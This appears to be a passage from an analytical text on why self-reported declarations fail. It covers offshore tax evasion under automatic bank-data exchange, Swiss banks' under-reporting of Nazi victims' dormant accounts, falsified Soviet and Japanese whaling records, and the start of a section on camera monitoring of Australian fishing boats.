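If deposits in havens then fall, the owners may have started declaring their money, or they may have moved it to another haven or into London property. To find out which, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, compared two kinds of transfers from havens to people in Denmark: those from the recipients' own accounts and those from other people's accounts, such as wages and fees. The new rules gave nobody a reason to change the second kind. The two series moved together until 2012. After governments endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others.

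The tax records suggest that owners had been hiding this money. For every 100 kroner they brought home, their wealth on record in Denmark rose by about 100 kroner. Their declared foreign wealth would have fallen if they had already declared the accounts, but it did not. Three years later the wealth was still on record, and the owners were paying about 2.2 kroner more in tax a year for every 100 kroner they had brought home.

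Without automatic exchange, the economists estimate, Danes would have had 30.1 billion kroner of undeclared foreign wealth in their own names.

| What became of the wealth | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and declared it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Foreign banks reported it but owners did not | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

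Hidden wealth fell by 67%, counting only what owners declared or auditors corrected. The margin of error is wide, from 56% to 95%. The baseline for hidden wealth is more believable because a separate estimate from global investment statistics puts it at 27.2 billion kroner. Evidence on wealth held through companies is more limited, but it also suggests a fall.

Reports from foreign banks work less well than domestic ones. Danes still failed to declare at least 16% of the income that foreign banks reported, compared with 0.2% of the income in domestic third-party reports. The Danish tax authority does not pre-fill returns with the foreign figures, partly because they contain many errors. When it audited the 100 taxpayers with the largest gaps between bank reports and returns, only about 45% had under-reported.

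Some foreign banks apparently send no reports. Boas and colleagues used Danish banks' transfer records to find 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020. The tax authority could match only 48% of them to a foreign report. It can normally match 68% of the reports it receives to a person, so it should have matched about 68% of the group if every bank had reported. The shortfall implies that banks sent no report for roughly 30% of the group, through non-compliance or loopholes. The people with no report probably had smaller accounts than average, since they held about 17% of the group's foreign wealth.

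Verification can also fail because the authority does not act on the data it receives. In South Africa, declared foreign financial income doubled to about $400 million a year when the exchanges began, but banks were reporting $800 million, as Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026) show in *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?* Leaving foreign income off the return raised the chance of an audit correction by only about one percentage point. Simply comparing tax returns with the banks' reports could have raised that chance to nearly 100%, but the authority presumably did not do this systematically, and many South Africans seem to have noticed the lack of enforcement.

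The *Global Tax Evasion Report 24* estimates that offshore evasion has fallen worldwide by a factor of three. That estimate relies heavily on evidence from Denmark, whose tax authority is unusually capable, and *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) warns that other countries may not see the same improvement. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026) compares CRS data with estimates of offshore wealth, and suggests that the reports cover between 38% and 93% of that wealth, depending on the country.

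### What an amnesty adds

Someone who has hidden an account for ten years can't easily start declaring it, because the tax authority is then likely to ask about earlier years. A higher risk of audit makes hiding less attractive but doesn't address this problem. An amnesty helps by letting people know in advance what they will owe for those years.

An amnesty also produces information that an audit would struggle to get. An auditor needs a suspect and some kind of paper trail, while amnesty participants provide the records themselves. The American programme required them to give details of their banks and of the people who had helped them, which could lead the IRS to other evaders.

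Few people use an amnesty unless they expect to be caught. A Danish amnesty that closed in July 2013, two months before governments endorsed automatic exchange, attracted 192 people. A French one ran from 2013 until the first exchanges in 2017, and the government presented it as a last chance before the bank data arrived. About 45,000 households declared €32 billion, compared with an estimated €7 billion in a programme that began in 2009.

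Davoine and colleagues compared what the French participants disclosed with what foreign banks later reported about the same people, and the figures matched closely. The number of French taxpayers declaring any foreign account also rose, from under 150,000 to nearly 400,000. But banks abroad reported on 2.1 million French owners for 2018. Although about three in ten of the accounts showed no positive balance, many people with money abroad were evidently still not declaring it.

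Amnesty records are a biased sample of evaders, though perhaps not badly biased. In Scandinavia, the very richest evaders were somewhat less likely to come forward than other evaders. Amnesty participants had hidden a little under a third of their wealth, compared with 40% for the HSBC clients.

### Where the money could go instead

In *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, Godar and Vergara (2026) estimate that around 7% of the world's household financial wealth was held offshore throughout 2001–2023. This steady share doesn't contradict the Danish results, since an owner can declare an account and leave the money where it is. Switzerland's share of offshore wealth has fallen, while those of Asian centres, Britain and the United States have grown.

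The United States collects data under FATCA but does not take part in the CRS. It sends some countries limited information, and its banks do not have to identify the people behind company accounts. Automatic exchange nominally covers 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but only 44% if money held in the United States stays secret. Many poorer countries receive no data, often because they can't meet the requirement to send data in return. Exchange misses 48% of the Middle East and North Africa's offshore wealth and 37% of sub-Saharan Africa's.

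Other owners moved their money into assets that the CRS doesn't cover. It covers financial assets, so money moved from a Swiss account into a house drops out of the reports. Parrinello reports that roughly $45 billion, about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. That is a substantial leak, but British property can't account for most of the money that left. Crypto-assets offered a similar way out, though there is much less evidence of how many people used them.

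A customer can also avoid being reported without changing banks, by having their company classified differently. Under the CRS, a bank must identify the people who control a "passive" company, which mainly holds investments, but not those who control an "active" one, which does real business. The customer makes the initial classification and the bank is supposed to check it. This is the failure condition in which the declarant decides what the definition covers, and a bank that wants to keep the customer has little reason to challenge the classification.

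Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked records of 37,000 accounts at a bank on the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth of customers from CRS countries, because the rules let it leave that reporting to other financial firms, such as funds and trust companies. Some of those firms belonged to the customers they were supposed to report on, so those customers were in effect reporting on themselves. Customers at greater risk of being reported also closed their accounts early.

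Governments are now extending automatic exchange to crypto-assets and property. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to sharing crypto-asset data that exchanges and wallet providers will have to collect from their users. Parrinello expected the rules to take effect in 2027, but France was due to begin in 2026 under a European directive, according to Chambers' *International Tax 2026*. Only 26 countries had signed up to the property scheme. It is also weaker, because governments will share only the ownership information they already have readily available, with no standard report from a third party. If a land register names only a shell company, a government may have little to share about the person who owns the house.

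## Swiss banks and the accounts of Nazi victims, 1962 to 1999

In the 1930s many people in Germany and its neighbours moved savings to Switzerland to keep them from the Nazis. The Nazis murdered many of them, and their accounts fell dormant, meaning that the bank no longer heard from the owner. Unlike in tax evasion through foreign accounts, where customers rely on their bank to conceal them, here the bank itself had something to declare. The owners who could have contradicted it were dead, and their relatives often didn't know which bank to ask.

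American banks must eventually hand unclaimed money to a state government. Switzerland had no such law, so the money stayed with the bank. Korman (2004), the judge who handled the victims' lawsuits in New York, saw this as one reason the banks kept quiet for half a century (*In Re Holocaust Victim Assets Litigation*).

### The banks search their own books

In February 1947 Swiss officials drafted a decree that would have made banks register unclaimed assets. The Swiss Bankers Association opposed it, and the government dropped it within six months. The association surveyed its members instead, and they reported victims' assets worth 482,000 francs. Gribetz and Reig, who oversaw the compensation payments for Korman's court, give this figure in *Special Masters' Final Report on the Swiss Banks Holocaust Settlement Distribution Process* (2019).

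The fullest history of these searches is *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts. The Swiss government appointed this panel, usually called the Bergier Commission after its chairman, in 1996. The commission attributes part of the low total in 1947 to the banks' differing definitions of a dormant account. Some banks counted an account as dormant only after ten or twenty years without contact, so the account of a customer whom the Nazis had killed in 1943 did not yet qualify. Union Bank of Switzerland had less excuse for reporting no victims' accounts at all, because in 1945 it had come across customers whom it knew the Nazis had deported.

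The banks could search effectively when Switzerland stood to gain. In 1949, in a deal over Swiss property that Poland had nationalised, Switzerland agreed to hand over the accounts of Polish residents who had given no sign of life since the war. The bankers soon found 598,000 francs in such accounts, more than they had reported about two years earlier for victims from all countries combined. Banking secrecy, which they regularly cited to heirs, did not prevent this.

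A second attempt at a law failed in 1956. Then the trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem drew the world's attention to the Holocaust, and in December 1962 Switzerland passed a decree. It required anyone in the country who held assets for a foreign or stateless owner to report them if the owner had not been heard from since 9 May 1945 and was a known or presumed victim of racial, religious or political persecution. In response, 46 banks reported 739 accounts holding 6.2 million francs.

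Gribetz and Reig give a higher figure for the same exercise, 1,374 accounts worth 11.2 million francs after interest. The decree also applied to insurers, trustees and private individuals, whose reports may explain some of the difference, but neither source reconciles the two numbers. Officials decided that 3.5 million of the 11.2 million francs fell outside the decree and left that money with its holders. Identifiable heirs received 3.7 million.

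When the issue returned in the 1990s, the banks ran another voluntary survey. A preliminary count in September 1995 found 893 dormant accounts, and the main count in February 1996 found 775, worth 38.7 million francs (about $32 million). The World Jewish Congress rejected the result (JTA, *WJC Rejects Swiss Survey of Unclaimed Bank Accounts*). The chairman of the US Senate Banking Committee objected that the banks had used different criteria in the 1960s and in 1995, and announced an inquiry into how they had searched (Congressional Record (1996)).

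In 1997 the banks published the names on 5,570 dormant accounts, seven times as many as they had counted the year before. Some of the increase may have come from savings and passbook accounts, which the banks had promised to include in the October list in their public notice *Fulfilling Our Commitment*. The lists covered dormant accounts from 1933 to 1945 regardless of who owned them, and some of the people named were Nazis. A tribunal in Zurich processed more than 9,000 claims and awarded only about 207 of the accounts to victims or their heirs.

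### Why the 1962 decree brought in so little

The decree let each bank decide which of its customers were presumed victims. Banks were supposed to refer doubtful cases to the Justice Division in Bern, but a bank that claimed to have no doubts did not have to refer any.

The banks ordered 14,186 blank forms and returned 1,184. Some of the rest were surely spares, so the asset figures are better evidence of under-reporting. Credit Suisse reported a fifth of the assets it had first identified as problematic. The Independent Commission of Experts found that some banks left customers off their lists if they weren't sure where the person had lived or whether the person was Jewish. They also left out people who had died in hospital, on the ground that this was a natural death. One bank left out a customer who died in the Dachau concentration camp on 13 May 1945, because the cut-off date was 9 May.

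Some of these omissions followed the text of the decree. One bank did not report a Jewish customer it knew to be a victim, because the customer was Swiss and the decree covered only foreigners and stateless people. This was a gap in the law rather than under-reporting by the bank. Treating death in hospital as proof that someone was not a victim is much harder to defend, since the decree referred to persecution and people can die in hospital from mistreatment.

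Banks missed other accounts because they did not search properly. A rabbi who worked for the banks said that the 1962 searches had concentrated on names that "sounded" Jewish, according to The Independent's *Hunt for Nazi loot in vaults fizzles out*. This would miss Jews with ordinary German names and most political victims. When a trustee had opened the account, the bank usually did not know whose money it was. The Bankers Association also advised its members not to search for customers in Eastern Europe. It had a good reason, since a communist government that learned of a Swiss account would probably have confiscated it, but the advice also saved the banks a lot of work.

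Heirs could have supplied the outside information that the authorities lacked, but the banks made this difficult. They asked relatives for account numbers and for death certificates, which Auschwitz did not issue. JTA's *Swiss Effort to Return Funds of Nazi Victims Not the First* points out that the banks kept demanding such papers even though the decree had relaxed banking secrecy so that heirs could be found. In May 1954 lawyers for the big banks had agreed to tell enquirers nothing about transactions more than ten years old, even where the files still existed. Relatives also had to pay for a search, with fees of 25 francs in some cases from the 1950s, 250 in the 1960s and as much as 750 in the 1980s.

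Meanwhile, banks stopped paying interest on many of the accounts but kept deducting charges, so the balances shrank. Swiss Bank Corporation alone closed 735 dormant accounts between 1945 and 1999 because fees had used up the money in them. The decree required only accounts above 100 francs to be reported, so fees could take an account below the threshold. Registering an account also cost money, in some cases more than 500 francs.

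The banks had more to fear from the questions that disclosure would raise than from losing the money in the accounts. The sums were small for them, and the Independent Commission of Experts found that the growth of Swiss banking in no way depended on these sums. During the war, the banks had often transferred customers' money to Germany on orders that the customers had signed under duress, and a bank that admitted this might have to pay a second time. Korman notes that a New York court held Credit Suisse liable for such a transfer in 1946. Bankers also believed that a reputation for secrecy would bring in new clients after the war.

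Banks risked almost nothing by staying silent. The Justice Department had assured them in 1950 that any duty to register would carry no punishment. The decree of 1962 did include penalties, but a bank that decided for itself what was reportable could easily avoid them. The authority had twice backed away from a law, and after the decree it did not check the banks' books. In the deterrence rule p(1 + f) < 1, both the chance of detection, p, and the fine, f, were close to zero.

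All five failure conditions were present in 1962, and they reinforced one another. Because only the banks had the records, a narrow definition or a cursory search could go unnoticed for more than thirty years.

### The Volcker audit

In May 1996 the Bankers Association and two Jewish organisations agreed to have outsiders examine the banks. They set up the Independent Committee of Eminent Persons under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Each side appointed three members, according to the title page of the committee's *Report on Dormant Accounts of Victims of Nazi Persecution in Swiss Banks* (1999). All of them backed the committee's findings, which makes the findings more credible than if either side had paid for its own investigation.

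Up to 650 accountants examined 59 banks, Swissinfo reported. They first worked out that about 6.9 million accounts had existed between 1933 and 1945. Records survived for 4.1 million of these. The auditors built databases of the surviving accounts and used computers to compare the owners' names with lists of victims. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, provided millions of names for the comparison, according to JTA's *Saga of Swiss Accounts Ends* (1999).

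The auditors then researched about 300,000 accounts individually, looking at where the owner had lived, when contact had stopped and how the account had ended. They concluded that 53,886 accounts had a "probable or possible" link to a victim. The *Glossary* of the American court case divides them into four categories.

| Category | Accounts | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,191 | The name matched a victim or claimant, and the account was dormant or had been closed after a dormant period |
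| 2 | 7,280 | No close name match, but other signs, such as an owner in Axis territory and ten years of inactivity after 1945 |
| 3 | 30,692 | The name matched a victim from Axis territory, but the account was closed and nothing directly showed dormancy or improper closure |
| 4 | 12,723 | A nominally foreign account with no name match and no evidence that the owner had lived in Axis territory |

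The evidence is much stronger at the top of the table than at the bottom. Two people can share a name, so a match may be a coincidence. For nearly half of the accounts in category 3, the match was neither unique nor nearly unique. An owner in that category may also have survived the war and withdrawn the money. About 8,400 of the accounts in category 4 came from two banks that mostly served Swiss customers.

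Auditors soon found duplicates and lowered the total to between 45,000 and 50,000, as Swissinfo's *Volcker Commission reaches end of the road* reported, and a further "scrubbing" left about 36,000. The Swiss banking regulator allowed 21,000 names from this list to be published. It refused to open a central database of all 4.1 million accounts to the claims process, although Volcker's committee had recommended one.

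The audit cost the banks hundreds of millions of dollars. Volcker said that too few records had survived to calculate the accounts' total value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Finds 54,000 Possible Holocaust Accounts in Swiss Banks*. The auditors did estimate a range of $642 million to $1.36 billion, which Gribetz and Reig used to plan the payments. An honest search by the banks in 1947, when most of the files were intact and many of the heirs were still alive, would have cost far less.

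### Did the banks miss nine accounts in ten?

The 53,886 accounts are nearly ten times the 5,570 that the banks had published two years earlier, and about seventy times the 739 counted in 1962 or the 775 counted in 1996. Each search counted something different, so these ratios don't measure how much the banks had hidden.

| Search | What it counted | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 decree | Assets still held for foreign owners whom the bank presumed to be victims | 739 |
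| 1996 survey | Dormant accounts opened before 1945 | 775 |
| 1997 lists | Dormant accounts from 1933–1945, whether or not the owner was a victim | 5,570 |
| 1999 audit | Accounts from 1933–1945, open or closed, with a probable or possible link to a victim | 53,886 |

The tenfold ratio is the least useful of them. The 1997 lists contained only accounts that were still open, while at least 30,692 of the accounts in the audit were closed. The lists also included people who were not victims. The audit found 2,726 accounts that were open, dormant and linked to a victim, which is fewer than the banks had published.

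The 1962 decree allows a better test because it defined which assets banks were legally required to declare. It covered only assets that a bank still held, which excludes accounts that the bank had paid out to the Nazis or that the owners had emptied themselves. The Independent Commission of Experts lists three groups of accounts from the audit that the decree might have covered: 2,726 that were still open, 983 whose balances the banks had apparently taken as profit, and 1,322 that fees had used up. If the banks still held all 5,031 in 1962, they left out almost seven accounts for each of the 739 they declared, or almost four if they held only the first group.

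Even these figures may be too high. About half of the balances outstanding in the 1990s were below 100 francs, the minimum for a report, though some would have been larger in 1962, before three more decades of fees. Leaving out half of the open accounts lowers the lower ratio to about two, and it falls to one if the banks declared 1,374 accounts in 1962 rather than 739. Some of the links to victims will also be false. By this rough estimate, the banks declared between an eighth and a half of the accounts they should have. That is serious under-reporting, but a much larger share than one account in seventy.

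The claims that followed provide another check. The banks had settled the American lawsuits for $1.25 billion, and the court's tribunal paid out $615.5 million for accounts that it could document, at an average of $115,889 each. That is about 5,300 accounts, or a tenth of the audit's original total. Some of the other accounts may also have been true matches, because nobody was left to claim where the Nazis had murdered a whole family, and relatives who never saw a name in print may not have known the account existed. But the tribunal gave claimants the benefit of the doubt where the banks had destroyed the evidence, so some of the 5,300 owners may have received their money long ago.

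### The accounts without records

The auditors had no records to examine for 2.8 million accounts. If victims had owned the same share of these as of the 4.1 million accounts with records, there would be another 36,000 accounts with a probable or possible link, or about 24,000 on the revised count. But we have no good reason to think the shares were equal. Many of the lost files probably belonged to customers who had closed their accounts in the normal way, which would make the true number lower. Small accounts emptied by fees were also especially likely to vanish from the records, and murdered customers could not object to the fees, which would make the number higher.

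The committee reported no evidence that the banks had systematically destroyed the records of victims' accounts or organised discrimination against victims. But in its summary, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Holocaust Restitution* (1999), it accused some banks of deceiving heirs and closing accounts improperly, and described a lack of diligence and "even active resistance" in response to earlier inquiries.

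The banks later relied on the first of these findings in court, where they denied any "systematic document destruction". Judge Korman called the denial part of a "Big Lie". Swiss law required banks to keep records for only ten years, and they had routinely thrown out older files even though they knew that survivors and heirs were asking for them. Korman's account is compatible with the committee's. The committee asked whether banks had singled out victims' files for destruction, while Korman objected that they destroyed old files of every kind and made no exception for the ones victims needed.

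In December 1996 the Swiss parliament banned the destruction of files that might matter to the historians' inquiry. The following month Union Bank of Switzerland was caught shredding documents from the period, which is harder to attribute to routine.

A bank that no longer had a file, for whatever reason, could truthfully tell an heir that it had no record of the account, so a penalty for lying would not have changed its answer. According to Gribetz and Reig, the court paid $7,250 each to 12,301 people who believably described a relative's Swiss deposit but could not prove it, mostly because the banks had destroyed the records.

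## Whale and fish catches before and after outside observation

Soviet whaling fleets kept excellent records, whereas Swiss banks could often tell heirs truthfully that they no longer had a file. Whaling crews measured and recorded the whales they killed, and the government kept the true figures secret at home while it sent false ones abroad.

The Soviet Union and 14 other states signed a convention in 1946 that set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The IWC limited the yearly catch, protected some species altogether and banned killing calves, nursing mothers and whales below a minimum length. Members had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. Every factory ship, a large vessel where crews cut up whales caught by smaller boats, also had to carry an inspector from its own country.

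Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports, according to *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014). In *A Whale of a Deception* (2009), written when many of the North Pacific records were still missing, the same biologists had suggested that more than 200,000 whales went unreported.

The omissions were far worse for protected species. *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union* (Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, 2009) shows that the fleets killed 48,702 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere and declared 2,710, or about one in 18. More than half of the humpback kills came in two seasons, 1959–60 and 1960–61. The fleets also killed 3,368 southern right whales and declared four.

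### Limits abroad and targets at home

State planners in Moscow gave each whaling fleet a production target. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, used interviews and formerly secret reports to work out how the system operated. Crews who met the target earned a bonus of 25% of their salary, and beating it by a fifth raised the bonus to 60%. The planners then often set the next year's target at whatever the fleet had just produced. A fleet that killed 1,100 whales against a target of 1,000 might therefore have to kill 1,100 the next year to earn the 25% bonus, with fewer whales left to find.

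Output was counted by weight, whether or not anyone could use it. When catchers delivered whales faster than the factory ship could process them, crews measured and recorded the rotting carcasses and threw some overboard whole.

Soviet planners set catch targets without regard to the IWC's limits. In 1966 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok*, a factory ship in the North Pacific, noted that 4,391 of its fleet's 6,006 kills broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Honest reporting would therefore have meant giving up most of the catch. Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, complained to the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov. By Mikhalev's account in *A Whale of a Deception*, Ishkov offered to stop the illegal whaling the next day if the biologists could tell him what to put in the Five-Year Plan instead.

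The IWC could do little to deter this. Only the whalers' own country could punish them, and the convention gave members no procedure for reporting each other's violations. Because the Soviet Union faced no fine, it gained by hiding its catch unless detection was certain.

### Inspectors who worked for the ministry

The national inspectors knew what the whalers were doing, but the ministry that ran the industry appointed and paid them. The inspectors spent seven or eight months at sea with crews whose bonuses depended on the catch. Alexei Solyanik, the most celebrated Soviet whaling captain, commanded two fleets, and his son Gennady became a whaling inspector.

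A report from the *Dalniy Vostok* for 1967 describes the inspectors' main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations of the whaling rules. That September the fleet was behind on its target, so it entered the Okhotsk Sea and killed 126 North Pacific right whales, a protected species. The inspectors listed a fine for only one of the 132 right whales the fleet took that season. They explained that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had followed the rules.

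Where inspectors did impose fines, the sums were tiny. On another fleet in 1968, they recorded 869 illegal whales and issued 91 fines to 21 people. The fines totalled 1,540 roubles (about $3,700), or less than two roubles per whale.

Some inspectors tried to do more. In 1968 inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* received two telegrams from Moscow at the same time. In one, Moscow called the killing of undersized whales unacceptable, and in the other it raised the fleet's target by 12,000 tons. The inspectors gave the captains and harpooners their strictest warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. The inspectors later received instructions to work with the fleet's managers to meet the plan. They concluded that no fine or reprimand could stop the killing while the target remained in place.

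In these reports, the inspectors are unusually frank about their own failure, probably because the reports were secret. They observed the catch well enough, but failed because they reported to a ministry that wanted the whales caught.

### Declaring whales that nobody killed

The fleets also reported whales they had not caught. In the North Pacific they killed 14,167 fin whales and reported 15,445, and they killed 7,698 sei whales and reported 11,363, both species that were legal to catch. Over the same years they reported only 11 of the 681 right whales they killed and none of the 145 bowheads. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* concludes that the over-reporting served to hide illegal catches.

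The first whale Mikhalev examined was a Bryde's whale, a species that lives only in warm water. The fleet had killed it in the Gulf of Aden on the way to the Antarctic. The senior biologist recorded it as a sei whale on the orders of the KGB officer on board. A Bryde's whale in the official log would have revealed that the fleet was hunting where it should not have been.

Ivashchenko and Clapham are less certain about the motive for the over-reporting as a whole. The fleets may have needed enough declared whales to account for the oil and meat they brought home. The historian Kurk Dorsey has suggested that the fleets wanted the season's shared limit to fill up early so that their competitors would have to leave. A quick look at the catch data did not support this.

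The invented whales make the totals understate the under-reporting. The species table in *Too Much Is Never Enough* shows a net shortfall of about 177,000 whales, slightly below the headline figure. This shortfall is partly offset by some 13,000 whales that the fleets declared in excess of their real catch of fin, sei and a few other species. Without them, it is about 190,000.

False details also did damage, even where the reported number of whales was right. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported many of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It lowered the minimum length for sperm whales from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

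### Clues at the time, proof decades later

Outsiders had good reasons for suspicion. New Zealand's shore stations caught 361 humpbacks in 1960 and 32 in 1962. The Soviet Union had just gone from two Antarctic fleets to four, although two could easily have caught its agreed share. In 1962 it reported finding two numbered steel tags, one in a sperm whale and one in a fin whale, but scientists had fired both tags into humpbacks. The Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated in 1965 that humpbacks were dying much faster than the declared catches could explain. He cited the two tags as evidence of illegal whaling, without naming the country responsible.

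Nobody at the IWC followed this up. Three independent experts who estimated whale numbers for the commission found the Soviet figures so odd that they left most of them out. Norwegian whaling companies discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960, but Norway did not raise it at the IWC because it feared the Soviet Union would walk out. So the fifth failure condition, an authority that cannot or will not act, applied even though the evidence came from outside the declarant's control.

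The truth about Soviet whaling came out by chance. In 1992 the South African biologist Peter Best complained that he had too few right whale foetuses to write a paper on pregnancy. An American colleague, Robert Brownell, mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president. Yablokov offered data on several hundred foetuses, although hunting right whales had been banned since 1935. In late 1993 he told a conference of marine biologists what the Soviet fleets had done.

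Former Soviet biologists then supplied the records. The fleets had kept a second log of the true catch, and scientists on board filled in a "passport" for each whale. The rules required them to destroy the passports after a few months, but Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of one fleet's work.

Even the secret files contain some false figures. In 1968 the scientists and inspectors of the *Vladivostok* fleet both recorded more than 120 bowheads, but the fleet's production report omitted them and listed extra fin and sei whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues find this strange, since the production report was also secret. A single internal document is therefore not proof of the real catch. The IWC has accepted the corrected totals as its official data, and they are more convincing where documents from different people on the same ship agree.

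### Japanese whales of exactly the right length

Once the true Soviet records were public, researchers could use them to check other countries' catch reports. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's reported sperm whale catches from the Southern Hemisphere with Tormosov's records from the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. Both countries hunted in the same waters over the same years, and until 1972 neither could legally take a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, a length few females reach.

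Japan reported that 5,686 of the 5,799 females it killed in 1960–71 (98.1%) were of legal size. On the Soviet ship, the true figure was 153 of 5,536 (2.8%).

| Length of females | Japan, 1960–71 | Soviet ship, 1960–71 | Japan, 1972–79 | Soviet ship, 1972–75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.0 m | 97 | 5,090 | 1,125 | 3,321 |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 16 | 293 | 388 | 661 |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 5,133 | 129 | 131 | 155 |
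| Over 12.0 m | 553 | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| Total | 5,799 | 5,536 | 1,665 | 4,153 |

In the early Japanese figures, 88.5% of all females are recorded within half a metre above the 11.6-metre limit, and almost none within half a metre below it. Body lengths in a wild population don't jump like that. A whaler making an undersized whale look legal has to report at least 11.6 metres and has no reason to report much more, so the false lengths pile up just above the limit.

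Bunching at a threshold does not always mean someone has lied. The incomes of self-employed Danes also clustered at a tax threshold, mostly without evasion, because people have some control over how much they earn. Whalers can't make a whale longer, but they can choose which whales to shoot. Perfect selection would explain why so few short females appear in the Japanese reports, but not why there are so many long ones. If the Soviet catch was a fair sample of the females in those waters, the Japanese gunners would have had to pass over about 200,000 short ones to find 5,686 of legal size. The Soviet crews had production targets measured in tons and went after the largest animals they could find, so their sample should, if anything, overrepresent long females.

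The males show a similar pattern. Japan reported 99.6% of them as legal-sized, although many came from waters where family groups include small, immature males. Gunners judging length by eye from a moving boat could hardly have been that accurate. PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* describes an earlier North Pacific comparison by the same two biologists. For part of August 1969, Japan claimed 30 times as many legal-sized females as a Soviet fleet working in the same area.

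In 1972 international observers boarded the factory ships, and the share of females in the Japanese data at or above 11.6 metres fell to 9.1%. In the Soviet data it rose slightly, to 4.1%. The observers can't be credited with the whole fall in the Japanese figure, because the IWC lowered the legal minimum to 9.2 metres in the same year. Whalers no longer needed to report a 10-metre whale as 11.6 metres long, and even honest whalers would have reported a smaller share of long females because they could now legally keep shorter ones.

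Clapham and Ivashchenko explain in a footnote that they use 11.6 metres as the yardstick for both periods because they want to test the catches from before 1972. This makes the two periods comparable, but it does not separate the effect of the observers from that of the new limit. The case for falsification therefore rests mainly on the bunching and the comparison with the Soviet ship, neither of which depends on data from after 1972. The later Japanese lengths follow a natural-looking curve, which suggests that whalers were no longer exaggerating them on a large scale. Clapham and Ivashchenko can't explain why Japan's share of long females was still more than twice the Soviet one.

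They also don't know whether Japan hid whales altogether or only changed their lengths. The IWC could have spotted the altered lengths without any secret records. Its scientists warned in 1964 that reported sizes often looked unnatural, with very many whales at or just above the minimum. The following year the commission spoke of "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the size rule, but took no action.

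### Observers from a customer's country

Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the IWC's members did not accept them until 1971. Soviet delegates kept adding conditions. They wanted a new division of the catch first, wanted the scheme to cover shore stations as well, and at one point insisted that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries. Japan often helped them delay. A secret Soviet report from 1961 gives a simpler reason for the Soviet position. It estimated that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets caught in the Antarctic were killed in violation of the rules, and predicted that the fleets would lose all of these catches if outside inspectors came on board.

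The observers seem to have ended the largest violations. In 1971–72, the last season without them, three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic took more than twice their quota of baleen whales, the group that includes blue, fin and humpback whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that unrestricted catches on this scale then stopped. But the observers don't explain the fall in the Soviet humpback catch in the Southern Hemisphere, which had already dropped from 12,945 in 1959–60 to two in 1968–69 because so few humpbacks were left.

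Some illegal catches and false reports continued on Soviet ships after 1972. By agreement, Japanese observers sailed with the Soviet fleets and Soviet observers with the Japanese. Ivashchenko and Clapham, drawing on former Soviet scientists, report that Japanese observers knew about at least some of the illegal catches and went along with them, at a time when the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes one Japanese observer who sat drinking vodka while the crew hauled an illegally killed blue whale on deck, and who either did not notice the whale or ignored it. The evidence for complicity comes largely from people who were there, and nobody has estimated how many whales were involved.

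The Japanese observers were formally independent, unlike the Soviet inspectors, who worked for the ministry whose ships they were watching. But Japan was buying the meat, and a strict report on a Soviet ship might have led to an equally strict one on a Japanese ship. Wage reporting has the same weakness in a small Danish firm where the boss and the employee both gain from a false report.

### Cameras on Australian boats

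On 1 July 2015 the Australian Fisheries Management Authority put cameras and gear sensors on boats in several fisheries. Captains already had to keep a logbook of the fish they kept, the fish they threw back and any contact with protected animals such as seabirds, turtles and dolphins. Those duties stayed the same, but analysts on shore now compared the logbook with footage of some of the hauls and told the captain what they found. The target was to review 10% of each vessel's hauls.

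The analysts sampled hauls rather than logbook entries, so they could find a bird that the captain had not recorded. If a captain leaves something out of the records for ten hauls, the random sampling rule gives a 65% chance that the analysts will review at least one of those hauls.

In *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2018) compared logbooks from the first two years of camera monitoring with those from the previous six years. They included only vessels that fished in all eight years, so that boats joining or leaving the fishery would not distort the result. That left 28 in the eastern tuna fishery, where boats set long lines with baited hooks.

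| Logbook entries per 1,000 hooks, tuna fishery | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Contacts with turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Contacts with seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

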